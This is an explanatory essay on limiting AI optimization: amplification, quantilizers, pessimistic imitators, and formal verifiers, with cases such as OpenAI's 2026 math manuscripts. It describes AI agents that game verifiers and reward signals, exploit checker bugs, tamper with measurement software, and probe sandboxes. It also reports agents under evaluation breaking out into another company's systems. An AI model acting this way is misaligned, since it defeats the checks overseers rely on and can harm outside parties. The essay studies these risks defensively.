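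*Iterated amplification* repeats this process and trains on the results. Suppose an assistant can do an hour of a person's work. A person divides a harder question into ten parts, has copies of the assistant answer them, and combines the answers. If the person spends an hour on this, the final answer represents 11 hours of work. The developer then trains a second assistant to give such answers directly, and the person uses copies of that one for still harder questions. After four rounds, each answer would represent 11,111 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

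Errors accumulate just as fast. If each hour of work is sound 99% of the time and any error spoils the answer, 90% of answers are sound after one round, 33% after two and about one in 70,000 after three. Amplification therefore needs checks at every level. The developer hopes that a person can supervise each round, because the person only has to judge how ten answers fit together.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* raises another objection, which applies whenever one agent reads what another has written. Suppose an agent produces a year's worth of research overnight and the developer puts it into the next agent's prompt. A model that infers where its prompt came from would have reason to suspect a hostile author. If the model assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to research appearing that fast by ordinary means, then with the hidden AI from the earlier example, the chance of a hostile author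 is 1%. After a second year's worth of research appears overnight, the chance is 91%. The model may eventually infer that a predictor like itself wrote the research, but it may not assume that this predictor is safe. Amplification adds to the problem by training the model on text that AI systems wrote.

How much this matters depends on whether a model infers where its input came from. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers such inference plausible for many fine-tuned models but is uncertain about models trained on human feedback, which might just treat the research as material to work with.

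Running the agents in parallel, on separate prompts that are each fairly likely, avoids the compounding but gives up long chains of reasoning. If each run has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of imitating a hostile AI, then 1,000 runs have a 9.5% chance of including at least one that does. The risk is much lower if the runs are safe or unsafe together. For example, if the model already assigns hostile AI a high or low probability, and only the developer is unsure which, a thousand similar prompts would be hardly more dangerous than one. Comparing the answers and keeping the majority answer might also help, unless a single hostile output can do damage before anyone compares it, for instance by attacking the computer it runs on.

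### Improving the base distribution in rounds

A developer can also train a new model to imitate the outputs of a quantilizer with q = 0.1, then use that model as the base distribution for the next quantilizer. The extra ability comes from repeatedly selecting outputs with high proxy reward.

The selection compounds, as it does with repeated distillation and with resets of the reference policy. If the imitation is perfect and the ranking stays the same, each round multiplies the permitted harm by ten, so after ten rounds the factor is

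10 × 10 × … × 10 = 10^10.

The last column assumes that the original model produces a catastrophe one time in a trillion, and the gains assume Gaussian scores.

| Rounds at q = 0.1 | Equivalent single q | Divergence from the original (nats) | Gain (standard deviations) | Limit on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.75 | 1 in 100 billion |
| 3 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 3.37 | 1 in a billion |
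| 6 | One in a million | 13.8 | 4.95 | 1 in a million |
| 10 | One in 10 billion | 23.0 | 6.51 | 1 in 100 |

Working in rounds greatly reduces the number of draws needed for very strong selection. Sampling directly at a q of one in 10 billion would take about 10 billion draws for every output. If each round trains on 10,000 selected outputs, ten rounds take only a million draws in total.

The table gives the worst case, in which catastrophic outputs rank near the top in every round. A developer can make this less likely by correcting the proxy between rounds. An output that scored well because of one proxy's error may drop out when the next proxy ranks it, but errors that all the proxies share still build up.

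New evidence about safety could also stop the factor from growing. If the laboratory draws 3 million outputs from the new model after each round, can reliably recognize catastrophic ones, and finds none, it can be 95% confident that the model's rate of catastrophic outputs is below about one in a million. The next quantilizer's limit is then one in 100,000, no matter how many rounds came before. But this is far weaker than the original guarantee of one in 100 billion after the first round, and a laboratory with 100,000 tasks could still expect up to one catastrophe.

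### Limiting only the effects that matter

A quantilizer treats every difference between actions as a possible source of harm. It limits how much more likely an unusual recipe becomes, even if only the choice of solvent is unusual. Taylor's paper on quantilizers suggests relaxing this limit. In *targeted-impact* quantilization, as MIRI summarizes it, the agent must have a low impact only in a restricted domain that its designers specify. This is meant to get much of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional increase in harm.

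In a simple version of the idea, not necessarily Taylor's own, the designers list the effects that could do harm and group together all actions that have the same combination of those effects. The agent may make each group at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, but within a group it can choose the highest-scoring action. If the hidden cost depends only on the listed effects, the expected cost is still at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

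Suppose the only harmful effect in the battery laboratory is a fire, and the designers know that only charging above the rated voltage can cause one. Experiment A then forms one group, with a base probability of 1%, and the other nine experiments form another. Within the second group, the agent always picks experiment B, the best one.

| Agent | Chance of A | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
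|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 5% | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Targeted version, q = 0.2 | 5% | 8.1 | 5.6 |
| Targeted version, q = 1 | 1% | 8.0 | 7.5 |

With q = 1, the agent causes fires no more often than people do, yet it earns twice their proxy reward. This better trade-off comes entirely from what the designers know about fires. If B released a toxic gas that nobody had listed, the agent would have raised B's probability from 4% to 99%, and the guarantee would not cover the damage.

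In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn questions whether Taylor's own construction has this advantage. He could not follow the argument, and the two designs seemed to him to produce the same algorithm because Taylor's section on targeted impact ends with the same condition as the one on ordinary quantilizers. In the simple version above, the two designs coincide if every action has different effects, since each group then contains a single action. The targeted version does better only when many actions share the same harmful effects but differ in usefulness.

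That makes it suitable for narrow technical tasks, where a safety engineer could write a fairly complete list. It is much less suitable for an agent that writes arguments for people, because almost any change of wording might affect what readers do.

### An imitator that asks for help

All of these proposals depend on a base model that imitates people accurately, even in situations its training data never covered. A Bayesian imitator averages over many possible models of a person, and an optimizer can exploit the unlikely ones. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a pessimistic imitator that gives each action the lowest probability among the models it considers, instead of the average.

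The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the person, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights as it watches the person act. It considers a model when choosing how to act only if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the more probable ones, where α is a small number that the designers choose. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and takes the action with that probability. With the remaining probability, it asks the person to choose.

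Suppose the imitator takes two models of the battery researchers seriously. The first gives experiment F a 60% probability and G 40%. The second gives F 50%, G 30% and the dangerous experiment A 20%. The imitator proposes F 50% of the time and G 30% of the time, never proposes A, and asks the researchers the remaining 20% of the time.

If the person's true model has prior weight w, then with probability at least 1 − α/w it always remains among the models that the imitator takes seriously. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so it never takes an action on its own that the person would never take. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the world restarts after each attempt, as if a learning driver got a new car after every crash. This guarantee also holds when the world doesn't restart, which is the case that matters for catastrophes.

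The imitator must not ask too often, or it would be no use. If θ is the chance of asking at a given step and N is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

N · (24/w + 12) / α³.

Because the sum is finite, the chance of asking must fall towards zero, although the imitator may never stop asking completely.

In a toy experiment, an imitator at a travel agency learned to recommend restaurants for three fussy clients, each with hidden preferences about four features. There were about half a million possible models of the human travel agent, and α was 10^(−14). Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. If all the models had equal prior weights, the formula would allow a sum of about 2 × 10^50, so the bound is almost useless here for predicting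 how often the imitator would ask.

The bound on bad events is similarly loose. Cohen and colleagues prove that an event becomes arbitrarily unlikely under the imitator as it becomes less likely under the person. But in a favourable case with two actions, 1,000 steps, w = 0.5 and α = 0.01, the formula limits the chance of a bad event only if the person would cause it less than about one time in 10^21,400. The proof shows that safety carries over in principle, but a real system may or may not do far better than the bound guarantees.

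The imitator alone is no more capable than the person, so superhuman results come from an optimizer that stays close to it. In their paper on KL budgets, Cohen and colleagues show that any policy within a given budget of the pessimistic imitator is also within that budget of the person. This is because the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so a policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the person. The same holds for a cap on probability ratios, because a policy that gives each action at most 1/q times the imitator's probability also gives it at most 1/q times the person's. When the plausible models disagree about everything, there may be no policy within the budget, and the optimizer then has to ask for help too.

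Nobody can yet build such an imitator for a realistic task. The mathematics requires the true model of the person to be on the list, and a list broad enough to make that likely would include every computer program up to some length. Limiting the list to fast programs makes the calculation possible in theory, but it would still be far too large to carry out. Designers would also have to set α well below w, and there is no general way to estimate w. A smaller α is safer but makes the imitator consult more models and ask more often.

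A developer might approximate this by training several neural networks separately on the same human data, called an *ensemble*, and having the imitator ask for help when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues think this could be a step in the right direction, but where a catastrophe is possible, they hesitate to recommend it without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant explanation of the data. Networks that learned from the same examples might all give overcharging the same small probability, in which case the imitator would never ask for help.

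## Strong optimization only where results can be checked

A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a developer can rely on the proof without trusting the agent that found it. A possible compromise is therefore to remove the limit on optimization for tasks that have a trustworthy *verifier* and keep the agent close to its base distribution for everything else. Some developers already weaken or drop the KL penalty when they train models on mathematics, though for performance rather than safety.

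### What a verifier has to get right

A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts an output that lacks the property it tests for. Its *specification* is the exact statement of that property, and it has to match what people want, because a sound proof checker can still certify a theorem that nobody asked about. Rejecting good outputs is a lesser fault, since it wastes work but doesn't let a wrong answer through.

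| Verifier | How it can accept something wrong | What a pass leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A bug in the checking program | Whether the formal statement matches the question, and whether the result is new or important |
| Test suite | Failures on inputs that no test covers | Security, side effects and anything else nobody wrote a test for |
| Physical measurement | Noise, or tampering with the instrument | Slow effects, such as ageing |
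| Learned judge | Persuasive or unusual outputs, unlike those in its training data | Whatever its human raters overlooked |

Proof checkers are by far the soundest of the four. Lean passes every proof through a small central program, the *kernel*, so people have to trust the kernel but not the proof's author. The kernel could have a bug, but mathematicians can recheck a proof with programs that other people wrote.

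A test suite covers only a sample of cases. Suppose an agent writes charging software for the battery laboratory, and the software overcharges a cell at one temperature reading in 10,000. A suite of 1,000 random readings would miss the fault about 90% of the time.

A persuasive argument can't change how much energy a battery cell stores, but picking the cell with the highest reading also selects for measurement error. If 1,000 cells all store the same energy and each reading has a random error of about 0.5%, the highest reading will be about 1.6% too high. Measuring that cell again corrects this error, but if the specification only calls for a test over ten charges, the results still can't show how the cell will perform after a thousand.

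A learned judge is a proxy reward of the kind that Gao and colleagues over-optimized, so it gives no reason to remove the limit.

### How search exposes a rare error

Suppose a verifier accepts every right output and one in a million wrong ones. An agent draws outputs from its base distribution until the verifier accepts one. If a share p of the outputs are right and the false acceptance rate is f, the chance that the accepted output is wrong is

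f(1 − p) / ( p + f(1 − p) ).

| Share of outputs that are right | Average draws until one passes | Chance that the accepted output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 500,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 million | 99.9% |

The same verifier works very well on ordinary problems but is useless on very hard ones. On the hardest problem in the table, the agent finds an error in the verifier about 1,000 times sooner than it would find a right answer. The false acceptance rate would have to be about one in 100 billion to give 99% confidence in an accepted answer to that problem. If a problem has no solution, such as proving a false conjecture, every accepted answer is wrong.

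A second verifier helps a great deal if its errors are independent. Two verifiers that each pass one wrong output in a million would together pass one in a trillion, and the 99.9% in the last row would fall to 0.1%. Two test suites would not bring this improvement if their programmers misunderstood the task in the same way.

Reinforcement learning doesn't solve this problem. A wrong output that passes earns the same reward as a right one, so the KL-regularized policy multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. In practice, training may find the wrong output first and reinforce it long before it produces a right one. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), which covers training with rewards from programs rather than learned judges, mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

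The example treats errors as random, which suits test suites better than proof checkers. A proof checker with no bugs never accepts a wrong proof, however long the search runs. But if it has a bug that an agent can exploit, then once the agent finds it, the checker will accept wrong proofs far more often than it did when developers tested it on ordinary ones.

### AlphaProof and the October manuscripts

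Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning, with Lean checking the proofs. It practised on millions of statements that a language model had translated into Lean from ordinary mathematical problems. Mistranslations did little harm in training, because Lean could still check a proof of a mistranslated problem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a companion system, AlphaGeometry, solved four of the six problems and reached the silver-medal standard, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). People translated the competition problems by hand, because a proof of a mistranslated problem would have earned no points.

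A much larger case followed on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation each.

Only some of the results have formal proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third at the time of the announcement, while Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives 42% of the main results. The figures may differ because OpenAI added proofs later or because the two outlets counted different things. If each family has one main result, 42% is about 156 results, which leaves about 216 without a Lean proof.

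For the first group, Lean has verified the formal statements, but people still have to judge whether those statements match the claims and whether the results are new. For the second group, people also have to check every step of the argument.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one of them and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Lean would not have accepted a proof that depended on a wrong sign. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

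Independent checks have covered little of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in formal proof at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, among the proofs that Lean has not checked. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the formalized share at about 42%.

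Some of the unformalized papers are hard to check. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. When she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one high-profile result, it called the result "a serious hallucination". Nobody can tell whether that judgment or the manuscript is wrong without a formal proof or an expert's audit.

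Weak checking is more dangerous with this many attempts. If about 3,600 of the 4,000 problems ended in failure, a review that wrongly passed 1% of the failures would add about 36 wrong results to the collection. A sound proof checker would reject every failed proof.

### True theorems that answer a different question

A valid Lean proof does not show that the paper accompanying it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof used the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)², whose product is negative between −1 and 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might have concluded that the original argument was correct.

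Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. One step in the paper controls the derivatives of a solution with four extra derivatives of the input. The closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. They say that Lean has not checked the paper's argument, but they do not say that the argument is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen believes that the Lean code solves the problem. Strong optimization checked by Lean would therefore justify trust in the formal theorem, but not in any explanation the agent writes alongside it.

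A checked proof may also prove the wrong theorem. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of the existence of *Yang–Mills theory*, a mathematical framework behind particle physics, and described it as part of another Millennium Prize problem. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence. The official problem statement does not accept this form unless the proof also establishes other properties, such as a mass gap. His objection is to what the theorem claims, not to Lean's check of the proof.

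Five physicists whom OpenAI had asked to review the work published their assessments. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit criticizes the assessments for mostly checking whether the Lean code agrees with the written claims. People have to make that comparison, though, because Lean cannot. The comparison doesn't settle whether the written claims answer the question that the prize poses.

Lean also doesn't test whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager said that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found useful solutions that were already in the literature.

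Bastounis and colleagues prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because ordinary language can be ambiguous without limit. This is a worst-case result, and a theorem is often much easier to read than its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, while the formal proof that Anthropic's agents wrote in September runs to 13 million lines, according to Quanta Magazine. A person can check that line and use Lean to check the proof. Checking the statement is much harder when it depends on long definitions, as it does for Yang–Mills theory, because an error in any of them changes what the theorem means.

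### Flawed tests and unsound reasoning

Software tests are weaker specifications than theorems. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems in which a model has to change code so that it passes tests. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4% of those audited, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a pass could reflect memory rather than skill.

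These tests wrongly reject some correct solutions, which under strong optimization also makes wrong solutions a larger share of those that pass. If the tests reject nine in ten correct solutions, the chance of producing a correct solution that passes falls tenfold, while the chance of producing a wrong one that passes stays the same. Training a model against such tests also gives it an incentive to guess what the tests require instead of fixing the fault.

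Even a correct answer says little about how the model reached it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small language models on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only right answers. They measured two properties of the reasoning that the models wrote before answering:

- *Causal importance* is how much the model's answer depends on the reasoning. Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning short at each token, made the model answer at once, and compared its confidence in the final answer with its confidence after the full text.
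- *Sufficiency* is whether the reasoning determines the answer on its own. They removed the answer from the text and asked another model to work it out, with and without the original question. The reasoning was sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer.

In the main experiment, which used a 3-billion-parameter model, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended close to zero, so the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote any reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

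This is less alarming because many of the puzzles apparently needed no written reasoning. On the tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. Yu and colleagues also raised both measures by fine-tuning on a few good examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning, or by rewarding the measures directly, which did not reduce accuracy. But a developer who rewards only the answer cannot assume that the written reasoning shows how the agent works, and may need to know how it works if the agent can do more than answer puzzles.

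### What a check on the output leaves open

The proposal protects only against wrong answers, but a correct output can also be dangerous. A program that breaks into a computer is easy to verify, since it either gains access or doesn't, and a chemist can measure the strength of a poison as reliably as the strength of a medicine. For tasks like these, a better verifier makes strong optimization more dangerous.

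The check also comes after the agent has acted. Suppose the battery laboratory removes all limits on its research assistant and judges it only by the measured energy of its best cell. The assistant might run dozens of dangerous experiments before producing an excellent cell, or alter the software that records the measurements. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke out of their test environment and into another company's systems.

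AlphaProof posed little risk of this kind because every action it could take was a step in a Lean proof. An agent with the same proof to write, but with a web browser, a command line and a large computing budget, has many other ways to raise its score. The case for unlimited optimization therefore depends on both limiting what the agent can do and checking what it produces. A capable agent searching for a higher score may find faults in its sandbox as well as in the verifier.

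When the task is to prove a theorem, a developer can restrict the agent's influence much further. The developer chooses the statement, lets the agent search inside a sealed computer, and deletes the proof after Lean has accepted it. The developer learns only that the theorem is true. This is a strong safeguard, but it discards the ideas in the proof, which mathematicians often value more than the result.

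Strong optimization is also hard to confine to one kind of task when a single model does everything. Reinforcement learning on mathematics changes the same network that later answers medical questions or manages somebody's files, and a proof verifier does not check that other behaviour. A developer could train a separate model for each checkable task and give it no other work, but these models would lack the flexibility that makes general models useful.

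### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose extending verification from an AI's answers to its actions. Their system has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of harm per year.

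In the battery laboratory, the world model might predict a cell's temperature from its chemistry and charging current, and the specification might require the temperature to stay below 60 °C. An agent could then optimize charging speed as strongly as possible, no longer constrained by human proposals, as long as each plan comes with a proof that the temperature stays below the limit.

The usual objection is that nobody can fully specify a plan that acts on the world. The proof covers only the model of the cell, and the real cell may have a manufacturing defect that the model leaves out. A plan could also keep the cell cool but release a toxic gas. For an agent that runs a company or advises a government, people would have to define harm mathematically and predict how millions of others would react. Searching hard for the best plan makes these gaps worse, because the fastest charging plan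 that passes is likely to be one for which the model underestimates the heat.

Supporters reply that the model doesn't need to be exact if it errs on the side of caution. For example, it can allow for every plausible defect and reject any plan that might overheat a cell with one of them. They also argue that the specification only has to exclude the worst outcomes, not capture everything people value. In addition, they say the laboratory can compare the model's predictions with the actual temperature and switch to a simple, safe charging plan as soon as the two differ.

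These replies work well for a battery charger, where engineers know most of the ways a cell can fail and can stop charging in time. They are much weaker for plans that depend on how people react, because an agent whose model includes every plausible human reaction might reject almost every useful plan. By the time observations contradict the model, it may also be too late to fall back safely.

A developer who doubts the world model could still use it together with mild optimization. Suppose one human plan in 20 passes the verifier, and a quantilizer samples from the best 1% of the plans that pass. Unlike an agent that takes the best certified plan, the quantilizer makes no plan more than 2,000 times as likely as it was among human proposals, so some protection remains if the world model is wrong.

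### How much work has a verifier

In mathematics, the share is growing fast. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and by November the company said it could repeat the work in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine reports that this turned up 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable according to Axiom. Machine translation into Lean was much less reliable as recently as May, when Meta claimed to have formalized 26 textbooks but the result was full of errors.

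Formal proof has uses outside mathematics. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that engineers use it to confirm that chip designs work, and that researchers in France have used it to find faults in software that calculates family benefits. Both tasks have rules that people can write down exactly. Most software has no complete description of what it should do, so its developers rely on tests.

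Results in physical science can be checked reliably, but the checks can be slow, and an accelerated test is only a proxy for the full one. There may be no way to check a new policy, a business strategy or a plan for aligning a more capable AI until its consequences arrive.

Even in mathematics, it is also hard to verify that a question is worth working on. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in the October release were so specific that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested the model had posed them itself. Lean can check the answers, but not whether the questions were worth three hours of computation.

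The part of a project that can't be checked limits how much strong optimization can speed up the whole. Suppose half of a research project has a trustworthy verifier, and strong optimization makes that half 100 times faster. If the other half takes as long as before, the project finishes about twice as fast. With 90% of the work checkable, it would finish about nine times as fast, and the other 10% would take up more than nine tenths of the new total time.
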